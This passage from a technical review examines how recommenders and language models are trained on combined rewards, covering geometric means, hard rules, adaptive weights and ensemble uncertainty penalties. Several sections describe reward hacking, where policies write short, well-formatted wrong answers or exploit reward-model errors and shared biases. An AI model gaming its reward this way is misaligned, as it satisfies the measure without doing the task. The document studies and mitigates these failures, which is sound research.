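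Another option is to make one reward a condition for another. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. The length reward was much easier to earn, and halving its weight barely changed how many answers ran too long. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A recommender could similarly count a click only if the user stays for at least 30 seconds, so most clickbait would earn nothing.

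### Making a low score costly

A sum lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another, however well developers scale it. If one item scores 0.9 and 0.1 and another scores 0.5 and 0.5, both sums are 1.0, so training on the sum favors neither item. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores' product, is 0.3 for the first item and 0.5 for the second.

The geometric mean also rewards the policy more for raising the lower score. For the lopsided item, raising the low score from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the geometric mean by 0.124, while raising the high score from 0.9 to 1.0 increases it by only 0.016. The sum increases by the same amount in both cases.

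*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which a ByteDance team published in November, applies this idea to online shopping. Its model arranges a whole page of products, short videos, live streams and ads. It picks items one at a time from a pool of candidates supplied by earlier systems for each request, rather than generating semantic IDs. The training loop is otherwise the usual one, with groups of 32 pages for each request.

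Reward models score each page for clicks, orders, sales value and repurchases within 14 days. For the first three, the team averages three models and subtracts a small penalty where they disagree. It then rescales each score within the group and combines the four:

sₖ = max(0.0001, (Rₖ − lowest Rₖ) / (highest Rₖ − lowest Rₖ))

r = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × s₃^w₃ × s₄^w₄

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The minimum of 0.0001 stops a single low score from reducing the whole reward to zero.

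That minimum still allows a severe penalty. With equal weights, a page with the group's best score on three measures and its worst on the fourth gets a reward of 0.1, while a page halfway up the range on all four gets 0.5. The rescaling also gives the lowest-scoring page the minimum however narrow the range is. If the predicted repurchase scores run only from 0.0100 to 0.0101, the geometric mean can penalize the page at the bottom as heavily as one with a real weakness, although the difference may be pure noise.

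It also can't help with an item that the reward models overrate on every measure. Some of ByteDance's measures share an ingredient that makes this more likely. The repurchase score adds up, over all the items on the page,

P(click) × P(purchase after a click) × P(repurchase after a purchase)

so an item with an overestimated click rate raises both the page's repurchase score and, probably, its click score.

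The team compared its method with others by using the reward models to predict how the generated pages would perform relative to pages from the old system.

| Training | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | +6.8% | +1.2% | −4.0% |
| GRPO | +7.5% | +26.1% | +20.6% |
| GDPO | +14.9% | +25.2% | +10.5% |
| Geometric mean | +7.7% | +31.3% | +28.7% |

The geometric mean did best on orders and sales value, while GDPO nearly doubled the predicted gain in clicks. The team cared more about orders and sales, so it chose the geometric mean. Results varied considerably over the three days of testing (the standard deviation for GDPO's sales figure was 10.5 percentage points), and the team notes that they don't establish a reliable ranking. The same reward models trained the policy and judged the pages, so the table can't show which method would be hardest to exploit.

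### Terms, multipliers and hard rules

Platforms also have requirements that predictions of user behaviour don't cover, such as limits on low-quality videos or on consecutive ads. When an item breaks a rule, developers can subtract a penalty from its reward, multiply the reward by a factor below 1, or prevent the model from choosing the item. The table shows the effect on two items that break the same rule.

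| Control | Item with a reward of 0.2 | Item with a reward of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hard rule | Cannot appear | Cannot appear |

Subtraction barely affects the high-reward item, which the policy would otherwise favour most. Multiplication reduces higher rewards by more and keeps the items in the same order.

Kuaishou's control on content farms was a multiplier. Once their share of what users saw passed the limit, the reward for each of their videos became

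r′ = α × r, with α between 0 and 1

Suppose a group contains a content-farm video with a P-Score of 0.4 and three other videos with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.25, so the content-farm video has the largest advantage. If α is 0.5, its reward falls to 0.2, which is also the new average, so its advantage is zero and training no longer promotes it. The method relies on rewards being positive, as the P-Score always is. Multiplying a negative advantage by 0.5 would make the penalty milder.

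The 9.59% fall in these videos' exposure, with watch time stable, is the easiest to interpret of the live results for combined rewards, because the change was small and had a specific target. The *OneRec Technical Report* doesn't give the values of α or the limit, so other developers can't tell how strong the intervention was.

*OneTrans-GSR* applies mandatory and optional rules while the model is choosing items. At each position on the page, a program checks every remaining candidate against rules on spacing, duplicates and quotas. The program excludes candidates that would break a mandatory rule, just as constrained decoding excludes invalid IDs. If a candidate would break an optional rule, the program subtracts 0.1 from its score, which multiplies its odds by about 0.90. For minimum quotas, the program also considers how many positions are left. If a page needs two more live streams and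 has two positions left, the rule counts against everything except live streams. The same rules apply in training and in live use, so the policy doesn't learn to depend on pages that it couldn't produce for users.

The program checks each rule separately, so the model can end up unable to satisfy them all by the end of the page. Some requests also start with a pool that cannot meet every rule. Even so, hard rules worked far better than rewards in ByteDance's comparison.

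| Method | Content-type violations | Category-spacing violations | Predicted gain in sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule reward added before standardising | 3.97% | 2.10% | Not reported |
| Rule reward standardised separately | 3.08% | 2.01% | +28.7% |
| Rules applied only while choosing items | 0.11% | 0.30% | +26.6% |

When the team added the rule reward directly to the main one, violations increased late in training. Training had become unstable, so the team left out the sales figure for this method. The other two sales figures differ by less than their day-to-day variation. The deployed system standardises the rule reward separately and also applies rules during generation.

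A mandatory rule keeps a forbidden item off the page however high its predicted sales. But such rules work only for properties that a program can check, such as an item's category or the number of ads shown so far. A program can't check whether a user will regret watching a video, so a platform still has to rely on the reward for that.

Controls during generation can also involve trade-offs. When ByteDance added a bonus to every ad's score, advertisers got more value as the bonus grew, but the share of visitors who bought something fell at every setting tested. The bonus makes this trade-off visible and easy to adjust without retraining the model.

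### What the live tests compared

| System | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec trained on the P-Score, Kuaishou | OneRec without this reward | Watch time +0.21%, time in app +0.26%, video views +0.17% |
| OneRec trained on the P-Score, Kuaishou Lite | OneRec without this reward | Watch time +0.71%, time in app +0.22%, video views +0.35% |
| Pantheon, four live-stream settings | Hand-tuned formula | Users who clicked +0.52% to +1.67%, watch time +0.26% to +1.77% |
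| S-GRec, ads on WeChat Channels | Production system | Sales value +1.19%, dislike rate −2.02% |
| OneTrans-GSR | Previous system for arranging pages | Sales value per user +2.63%, repurchase rate +2.03% |

The OneRec rows show the effect of reinforcement learning with the P-Score. They are encouraging because training on the predicted view-through rate alone had sharply reduced views when the model generated 32 items. But all three measures count how much people watch, and the comparison doesn't include likes, follows or dislikes. Kuaishou also did not publish a test of whether the P-Score is better than a weighted sum of the same predictions.

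Pantheon's test compares a learned score with a formula, but the score only ranked streams that another model had retrieved. A policy trained on the score has far more opportunity to exploit its errors. In the setting with the largest gains, the new system also showed users 1.93% more live streams, a larger increase than in clicking users or watch time, so some of the gains may reflect greater exposure.

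S-GRec's test evaluated the judge and the rule for combining rewards at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. The lower dislike rate is still useful evidence, because a system that increased sales by annoying people would probably raise it. Zhang and colleagues report much larger gains for OneMall, with sales value up by 4.9% to 14.7% depending on the type of content, but their tests evaluated new semantic IDs, a new model and a new reward together.

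ByteDance's week-long test assigned users at random and kept the earlier retrieval and ranking stages the same, but replaced everything after them, including several page generators and the model that chose between their pages. The gains therefore can't be credited to the geometric mean, and none of these tests compared it with a sum on real users. The increase in repurchases makes one kind of reward hacking less likely. If the policy had raised sales by pushing products that people regretted buying, fewer customers should have bought again within 14 days.

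## How a combined reward can be exploited

Even when every component of a combined reward measures something worthwhile, a policy can raise the total through whichever component is easiest to increase.

### Different items with the same total

OneMall's reward gives one purchase the same weight as 30 clicks. If we ignore the reward's third term, a novelty lamp that 36% of shoppers would click on and 0.2% would buy scores 0.36 + 30 × 0.002 = 0.42. A water filter that 12% would click on and 1% would buy also scores 0.12 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.42. GRPO therefore gives both products the same advantage, even though one in 180 people who click on the lamp would buy it, compared with one in 12 for the filter.

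Yuan, Fan and colleagues (September 2026) call this profile aliasing in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, which studies language models, not recommenders. An output's profile is the list of its separate scores. A tie is harmless if a purchase is worth thirty clicks. But if the weights are only a rough guess and products like the lamp are much easier to find, the policy will fill its recommendations with those products.

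Standardising each reward separately, as in GDPO, preserves more distinctions but not all of them. Suppose two outputs pass only the first of two tests and a third output passes only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal. GDPO gives the outputs advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 on the first test and the same numbers with the signs reversed on the second, so with equal weights they cancel when added. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here, which is true for each test separately but not for the equally weighted sum.

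Xie, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied GDPO's method to recommendation at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. They argue that adding up clicks and watch time before standardising causes "reward collapse", in which different user behaviour produces identical advantages. Their recommender is an 8-billion-parameter language model that writes lists of six items as ordinary text, without semantic IDs. On Amazon beauty products, reverting to a plain weighted sum lowered NDCG@10 to 90% of the full method's score. This test is indirect because the Amazon data contain reviews, not the clicks and viewing times that motivated the method.

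SAGE also includes an entropy penalty, meant to push the policy harder away from a badly scoring list if the list is repetitive too. The training step is multiplied by r/Φ, where r is the ratio of the list's new probability to its old one, averaged over its tokens, and

Φ = max(1, (1 − r)/λ), with λ = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(max(0, H̄ − H))

H measures how varied the list is, and H̄ is the recent average. A repetitive list has a larger λ, which is supposed to make Φ smaller and the step larger. The printed formula can't do this because r is positive and λ is at least 1, so (1 − r)/λ is always below 1 and Φ is always 1. The code presumably differs from the printed formula, since removing the penalty lowered the variety of recommended categories to 78% of its former level.

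The team also trained OneRec's architecture with SAGE, and this test separates the effect of the training method from that of the language model. On the beauty data, when SAGE replaced OneRec-V2's own algorithm, recall of rarely reviewed products rose from 3.3% to 6.2%, but recall in the top five fell from 6.5% to 6.1% and NDCG@10 hardly changed. Some printed figures for other models are impossible, such as a recall that is lower for the top ten than for the top five, so small differences in these tables deserve little weight.

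### How easy rewards take over

Yuan and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the required format and length. Answers of up to 2,800 tokens received the full length reward. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards must therefore have risen from a combined 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2, as the policy learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

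Recovering from this is difficult because a group with no correct answers provides no training signal for accuracy. Each group here had eight answers, so if every problem were equally hard, an accuracy of 25.8% would leave about 9% of groups with no correct answers, and an accuracy of 9% would leave 47%. Yuan and colleagues call this trap shortcut lock-in.

The paper describes the overall failure as aggregation-induced reward hacking because none of the three rewards was faulty. But the policy did increase the sum it was trained to increase, so this is a failure only because the designers cared more about correct answers than their equal weights implied.

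Standardising the rewards separately doesn't prevent an easy one from dominating. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dropped. The share of overlong answers clearly rose only when they cut the length reward's weight to a quarter.

It is also hard to guess which reward will be easy to learn. *SAW* (2026), another study of language models, found that correctness levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. A reward's scale can also matter more than its difficulty. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to use software tools, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was at most 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, none of the trained model's outputs followed the required format.

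*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender in which a language model writes short tags for products that a user might want, and other components find matching items. The language model's rewards cover accuracy (how many of the product categories the user later chose match the tags), quality as judged by a reward model, and the diversity and length of the tags. Diversity is easy to increase without knowing anything about the user, for example by giving everyone tags for hiking boots, baby formula and guitar strings.

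When the team summed the four rewards, diversity dominated late in training and accuracy declined. HR@30, here the hit rate for product categories, was 29.20% after supervised training and 27.38% after reinforcement learning on the summed reward.

The team then made the accuracy reward conditional on minimum scores for the other three:

R = R_accuracy if quality, diversity and length all reach their thresholds, and 0 otherwise

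Suppose one set of tags scores 0.4 for accuracy and 0.5 for diversity, and another scores 0.2 and 0.8. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, the second set gets the higher reward, 1.0 to 0.9. With a diversity threshold of 0.5, the first set gets the higher reward, 0.4 to 0.2, because diversity beyond the threshold adds nothing. The version with the threshold reached an HR@30 of 32.60%.

That is strong evidence against the plain sum, although HR@30 measures almost the same thing as the accuracy reward and doesn't measure whether users would have valued the extra variety. Thresholds also have a drawback early in training, when every output in a group may miss a threshold and earn zero reward.

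### Adjusting the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues proposed a different remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which recalculates the weights as training proceeds. It increases the weight of a reward that is low compared with the others, unstable or no longer improving. For reward i, it calculates

- shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(5 × (m − μᵢ))
- volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/μᵢ
- progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−5 × Δᵢ)

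Here μᵢ is the reward's running average, m is the mean of these averages over all the rewards, σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation and Δᵢ is the latest change in μᵢ. The function softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) is near zero for very negative x and close to x for large positive x. With K rewards, the weights are

wᵢ = K × SᵢVᵢPᵢ / Σⱼ SⱼVⱼPⱼ

so they always average 1. Suppose accuracy averages 0.10, format and length each average 0.95, none is changing, and each is simply pass or fail. The weight on accuracy becomes about 2.87 and the other two about 0.07 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer, which earned 2 under equal weights, now earns about 0.13. A correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 2.87.

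The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and scored out of 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal weights made the model much worse at mathematics. AMRP reversed the loss and added almost five points, but its average over the three criteria was lower, so it is better only if accuracy matters most. That is a reasonable assumption for mathematics, where a tidy wrong answer is useless, but a recommender rarely has one component that is so clearly more important than the others.

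The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting the weights and how much from giving accuracy a large weight. Yuan and colleagues tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others, which gave an accuracy of 45.9. With those weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer scores the same as a correct one that fails on format and length. They report no test of weights such as 2, 0.5 and 0.5, under which every correct answer would score higher than every wrong one.

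Part of the damage was specific to GRPO. With GDPO, fixed equal weights gave an accuracy of 52.5, and AMRP raised it to 57.2. Most of the results come from single runs, and 60.7 is the highest accuracy among the twelve AMRP settings tested.

AMRP did better on questions that required cited sources. It improved both correctness and citation quality for both models tested, so the result doesn't depend on which measure matters more. For Llama-3.1-8B, correctness rose from 37.4 under fixed weights to 65.7, and citation quality rose from 81.0 to 85.4. When the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, AMRP gained less than one point.

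AMRP's formulas would run into problems in recommenders. Users follow an account far less often than they click, whatever the policy does, so a low average for follows doesn't mean that training has neglected them. A reward may also be unstable because the reward model is unreliable, in which case AMRP would give more weight to the least trustworthy prediction. *Taiji* (2026) proposes adaptive weights for an industrial recommender, to balance a language-based reward against the predicted rate of clicks that lead to purchases.

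### Weights as business decisions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning policy at Pinterest that sets the weights of the formula that ranks ads, choosing among 1,000 combinations for each ad request. The team varied the reward and tested each version on live traffic, which is rare, though the system isn't a generative recommender. The rewards combine estimated revenue with predicted probabilities of a click, a click lasting more than 30 seconds and a conversion, such as a purchase. The table gives changes relative to the production system.

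| Reward | Revenue | Click rate | Rate of clicks over 30 seconds | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue plus clicks, same weights for all campaigns | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |
| Revenue plus user actions, weights set by campaign type | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |

The revenue-only policy may not have increased revenue. Its 0.23% gain is only slightly larger than the 0.16% fall in the last row, which the team marked as statistically insignificant. Conversions fell by much more.

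The other two rows are harder to rank. Some advertisers pay for their ads to be shown, whether or not anyone clicks. For those campaigns, using the same click weights as everywhere else raised the click rate by 15.87% but reduced the number of ads shown by 2.41%. The policy gained clicks, which the reward counted, but delivered fewer of the showings these advertisers were buying. How many clicks make up for one lost showing depends on whose interests come first, so no experiment can settle it.

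A platform can avoid combining its goals into a single total, but it still has to decide how much weight each goal gets. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) uses separate decoders, the parts of the model that generate IDs, for goals such as watch time and sharing, and sets how many candidates each decoder supplies. Allotting more candidates to long views raised recall of videos that users watched at length by 0.10%, but slightly lowered recall of videos they liked.

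Reward components can also help each other. *ProRL* (2026) trains a recommender to lead users gradually towards a chosen item, with one reward for clicks along the way and two for increasing the user's interest in that item. On the film dataset MovieLens-1M, removing the click reward lowered each interest measure more than removing that measure's own reward did, probably because users who stop clicking can't be led any further. One measure fell from 2.85 to 2.13 without the click reward and to 2.23 without its own. Developers therefore can't assume that removing one component will improve the policy's performance on the others.

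### Facebook's point system

In one well-documented case, Facebook changed such weights in its News Feed after seeing their effects. In late 2017, users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. According to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, internal documents show that the company planned that December to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". Facebook introduced the term publicly in January 2018, as Gizmodo notes.

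*What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the points from The Wall Street Journal:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on how the people involved were connected. The team had little more than a month to choose the weights. According to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT, they used surveys of tens of thousands of users and an analysis of company data, but also trial and error and human judgement.

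Emoji reactions on Facebook had been worth five likes since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Nieman Lab (2021) reports the reasoning that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so indicates a stronger emotional response. But "angry" had the same weight as "love", so a post with 100 angry reactions got 500 points, more than a post with 400 likes.

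The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that one employee warned the change could favour controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to the Post article as excerpted by beSpacific. Facebook eventually cut the weight of "angry" to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* dates this to about four years after the emojis were introduced in 2016, and attributes it to evidence that users disliked seeing angry reactions.

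The 2019 finding doesn't prove that the weights spread misinformation, since misinformation might attract anger under any formula. Facebook's score was a ranking formula rather than a reinforcement learning reward, and it could only reorder posts that people had already written.

### Components that share the same bias

Facebook could correct its formula by changing one weight, but changing weights helps much less when all the components favour the same items for the same reason. This is a particular risk in recommendation because platforms usually train the models behind the components on the same logs.

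Li and colleagues showed with SASRec that an item's average score can outweigh information about the individual user. They repeated the experiment with three other scoring models. GRU4Rec reads the user's history with a recurrent network, the two-tower model represents users and items separately and then compares them, and the third model estimates a click probability for each user-item pair. The table shows how many different items the policy, using semantic IDs, ranked first for at least one user. The corrected reward subtracts each item's average score and divides the result by how much that item's score varies between users.

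| Scoring model | Beauty: original reward | Beauty: corrected | Sports: original reward | Sports: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 837 | 1,915 | 169 | 1,652 |
| GRU4Rec | 864 | 1,707 | 207 | 1,089 |
| Two-tower | 502 | 2,486 | 412 | 3,079 |
| Click probability | 281 | 1,804 | 43 | 1,095 |

Before reinforcement learning, the counts were 1,317 for beauty and 840 for sports, so all four scoring models narrowed the recommendations on both datasets. They also did so when each product had its own token, so the recommendations narrowed in all 16 combinations. Adding the four scores together would probably not have helped, because the sum would still contain every item's average.

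The correction increased variety in all 16 combinations, but it sometimes reduced accuracy. With the two-tower model on sports products, variety rose more than sevenfold, but HR@10 fell from 4.75% to 3.92%. A small number of items accounted for much of the narrowing. In tests with SASRec, correcting only the 1% of items with the highest average scores (about 78 of the 7,819 beauty products) produced 27% to 44% of the variety gained by subtracting the average for every item.

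A reward component trained on the same logs may also add little. *GFlowGR* (2025) combined several rewards for a generative recommender and found that the score from a conventional recommendation model contributed only marginally. It attributes this to the conventional model being less accurate than the generative recommender.

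## Using uncertainty to limit the reward model's influence

A reward model gives each item a single score, whether the score is based on thousands of similar viewings or is little more than a guess. If developers could tell which scores are guesses, they could make training depend less on them. Some developers subtract a penalty from scores that look unreliable. Others leave the scores unchanged but apply reinforcement learning only to examples where the reward model seems reliable.

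### Noise, ignorance and the policy's own confidence

Suppose a reward model predicts a 30% chance of a click for each of two videos. The platform has shown the first to 10,000 similar users, of whom 3,000 clicked, and the second to ten, of whom three clicked. Nobody knows whether the next user will click on the first video, but its click rate is almost certainly between 29% and 31%. The second video's rate could easily be 15% or 50%.

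Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, is the unpredictability of individual users, while epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, is a lack of knowledge about the rate. More data reduces only the ignorance. Noise does little harm to a policy that serves millions of people, because it averages out. Ignorance is more dangerous because the reward model's estimates can be far off, and training favours the items it overestimates most.

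The policy's own confidence, which is the probability it gives to an item, is also a separate measure. A policy can give an item a probability of 90% even if the reward model's estimate for that item is very uncertain. Reinforcement learning can produce this combination by itself, because it keeps raising the probability of items that the reward model overrates.

It is hard to measure what a reward model doesn't know without also measuring noise in its training labels. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for chatbots to output a mean and a standard deviation, from which they calculated an uncertainty score. The score was 48% to 110% higher on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, than on ordinary chat. But it also rose when they added noise by reversing some of the preference labels in the training data.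 A penalty based on this score would therefore also count against outputs that people disagree about, even when the model has plenty of data on them.

Uncertainty peaked when half the labels were reversed and fell as more were reversed, because the labels became consistent again, though wrong. The same could happen with a recommender's log. If misleading headlines reliably get clicks, a reward model will predict those clicks with high confidence.

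### Subtracting a penalty for disagreement

Developers often estimate ignorance with an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting values or training data. The models tend to agree about items with plenty of data and to disagree about the rest. With μ for the average of their predictions and σ for the standard deviation, the reward becomes

r = μ − κσ

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Take one item with a score of 0.60 ± 0.20 and another with 0.55 ± 0.02. Without a penalty, the first item ranks higher. With κ = 1, the scores are 0.40 and 0.53, so the second does. The order changes when 0.20κ − 0.02κ exceeds the first item's lead of 0.05, which happens once κ is above about 0.28.

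*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives several such rules from one formula:

r = −β log(average of exp(−rⱼ/β))

Here rⱼ is the prediction of ensemble member j, and a smaller β means more pessimism. The result approaches the plain average of the predictions as β grows, and the lowest prediction as β approaches zero. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), so doubling the disagreement σ quadruples the penalty. In the example above, the order changes when β falls below about 0.40.

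A policy with a strong uncertainty penalty rarely shows new videos because they have little data, so the platform doesn't collect the data that would reduce the uncertainty. Exploration methods such as upper confidence bounds instead add a bonus for uncertainty. A platform that relies on new material may need both, with the penalty applied to most of its traffic and exploration to a small part.

ByteDance's shopping system, *OneTrans-GSR*, uses a very weak penalty (κ = 0.01). It trains three reward models from different random starting values and assigns each batch of training data to one of them in turn, so each learns from a different part of the log. In a live test, the team compared this ensemble with a single reward model, using the same control group for both.

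| Reward used in training | Predicted gain in sales value | Actual gain in sales value per user |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | +33.7% | +1.41% |
| Three models with penalty | +28.7% | +2.63% |

The single model led to a higher predicted score but a smaller actual gain, as we would expect if the policy had exploited that model's errors. The team is more cautious, because the predicted score for a page and the sales value per user are different measures. Both actual gains over the old system are statistically significant, but the difference between them may not be.

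The team points out that the test also can't isolate the effect of the penalty, since the ensemble version averaged several predictions and split the training data as well. With κ at 0.01, the penalty probably contributed little, because it can change the order of two pages only if their standard deviations differ by more than 100 times the gap between their average scores. The improvement more likely came from averaging three models.

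### Errors that every member shares

The ByteDance team also warns that its method leaves any bias shared by all three models uncorrected. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much this matters. Suppose J reward models have errors with the same standard deviation s and an average correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average's error = s² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J

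expected variance between members = s² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

As with two combined measures, a higher correlation makes the average less accurate, but it also reduces the disagreement. With three models, errors of 10 points and a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 9.3 points, but the models differ from one another by only about 3.7. Using the disagreement as the margin of error would therefore underestimate the error by a factor of 2.5. Adding models barely helps at this correlation, since three are equivalent to 1.15 independent models and a hundred are equivalent to 1.25.

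Afrin and Shihab prove that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its models share. If every model overrates clickbait by 10 points, the scores are identical to those of accurate models in a world where clickbait really is 10 points better. Finding the error requires outside evidence, which is also imperfect. When researchers compare the ensemble with a single standard, any noise in that standard looks like an error shared by every model. Using two standards with unrelated errors solves this problem, because only the ensemble's real errors show up against both.

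Reward models for recommendation are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same log. Dividing the batches among the models, as ByteDance does, only gives each one a different sample of the same biased data.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a similar result for the trained policy. If n reward models share no bias, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves it. If they share a bias, adding models brings the policy closer to the one that is optimal for their biased average.

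Experiments with language models agree with the theory. Eisenstein and colleagues subtitled their study of ensembles "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, ensembles worked better when their members differed before fine-tuning, but some failures went undetected by every member.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), averaging the judgements of four models from different families did not prevent reward hacking. The researchers used this average as the reward to train a language model on school mathematics problems, and one of the four judges was the model in training. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the average judgement kept rising. The reward had no penalty for disagreement between the models, so the experiment shows only the limits of averaging.

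Sun and colleagues found that reward hacking began after about 1,500 training steps with a single reward model and only slightly later with an ensemble of five. Their method, which subtracts an uncertainty score from the reward, delayed hacking until about step 3,000 and reached a higher peak in true reward. They measured true reward with another reward model trained on the other half of the same preference data, so they would have missed any errors that both models learned from that data.

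A different approach doesn't depend on disagreement at all. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the reward and the true objective have a correlation of c on the behaviour of a reference policy. They then train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true objective that fits this assumption. After standardising the rewards, this amounts to maximising

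c × R − √(1 − c²) × √(χ² − R²)

where R is the policy's average reward and χ² measures how far it has moved from the reference policy. The penalty's weight relative to the reward is 0.48 when c is 0.9 and 1.73 when c is 0.5, so a less trustworthy reward keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

This method does protect against shared errors, because the worst case includes them. It most heavily penalizes recommending an item more often when the reference policy rarely recommends it. Raising an item's probability from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to χ², while raising one from 0.001% to 1% adds about 10. But a platform can't calculate c without knowing the true objective. The method had better worst-case results than an earlier method on five general reinforcement learning problems, but it would need separate testing on recommenders.

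### Pessimism in offline recommender learning

Researchers used uncertainty penalties in recommendation before generative recommenders became common. In offline reinforcement learning, they first use logged data to build a simulator, or world model, which predicts each user's feedback on any item. They then train a policy in the simulator, reducing the reward wherever the prediction seems unreliable.

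*ROLeR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared several such methods. One of its datasets, KuaiRec, is unusually good for this comparison because its test data contain the responses of 1,411 users to nearly all of 3,327 videos. The researchers could therefore score a policy on users' actual responses, even to videos that an ordinary log would leave out. Each simulated session lasted up to 30 recommendations but ended early if the policy repeated a category too soon.

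| Method | Total reward | Reward per recommendation | Session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty penalty (MBPO) | 12.0 | 0.77 | 15.6 |
| Ensemble penalty (MOPO) | 11.4 | 0.89 | 12.8 |
| Uncertainty penalty and diversity bonus (DORL) | 20.5 | 0.77 | 26.7 |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 1.23 | 27.0 |
| Training on users' true responses | 36.7 | 1.56 | 23.6 |

The ensemble penalty improved the average recommendation by 16% but shortened the sessions, so the total fell slightly. The sessions probably got shorter because familiar videos come from fewer categories. The policy's recommendations did become more concentrated in popular categories. On the other three datasets, the totals with and without the penalty differed by at most 1.5%.

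ROLeR changes the reward estimate as well as the penalty. It averages the feedback that the most similar users gave on an item, then multiplies this average by 1 − d, where d is the average distance to those users. If similar users gave a video 0.8 on average, the reward is 0.72 when d is 0.1 and 0.48 when d is 0.4.

On KuaiRec, the new reward estimate mattered more than the new penalty. An improved version of DORL had a total of 24.4. Adding only the new penalty lowered it to 23.5, adding only the new reward estimate raised it to 30.7, and adding both raised it to 33.2. On Coat, a small dataset of shopping ratings, each change alone added 1.2 points to a total of 71.4, while both together added 4.8. The penalty seems to work best when it measures the reliability of the same estimate it corrects.

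These results may not carry over to large platforms. KuaiRec's training data cover 16% of all user-video pairs, far more than a real log, which makes it easy to find similar users who have seen the same video. For the three other datasets, the researchers had to estimate the missing test feedback with another model.

*Reward Balancing Revisited* (Shu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into predictions, to generate several reward predictions for each user and item. The reward is the average of these predictions minus a multiple of their variance, plus bonuses for diversity. The method's totals were higher than ROLeR's on all three datasets tested, including 78.2 against 76.2 on Coat.

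Replacing the diffusion model with a conventional one hurt more than dropping the diversity bonuses on Coat, but less on the short-video dataset KuaiRand. On Coat, the two changes lowered the total to 72.4 and 74.2, respectively. On KuaiRand, the full method scored 14.1, and the same changes lowered that to 12.1 and 11.3. Replacing the diffusion model changes both the predictions and the penalty, so this study doesn't isolate the penalty's effect either.

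### Using the policy's confidence instead

*Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own confidence, without a learned reward model. The method, UGR, gives the logged item a reward of 1. To punish confident mistakes more than tentative ones, it divides a total penalty of 1 among the wrong items in proportion to the probabilities the policy assigns them. If three wrong items have probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, their rewards are −0.75, −0.125 and −0.125.

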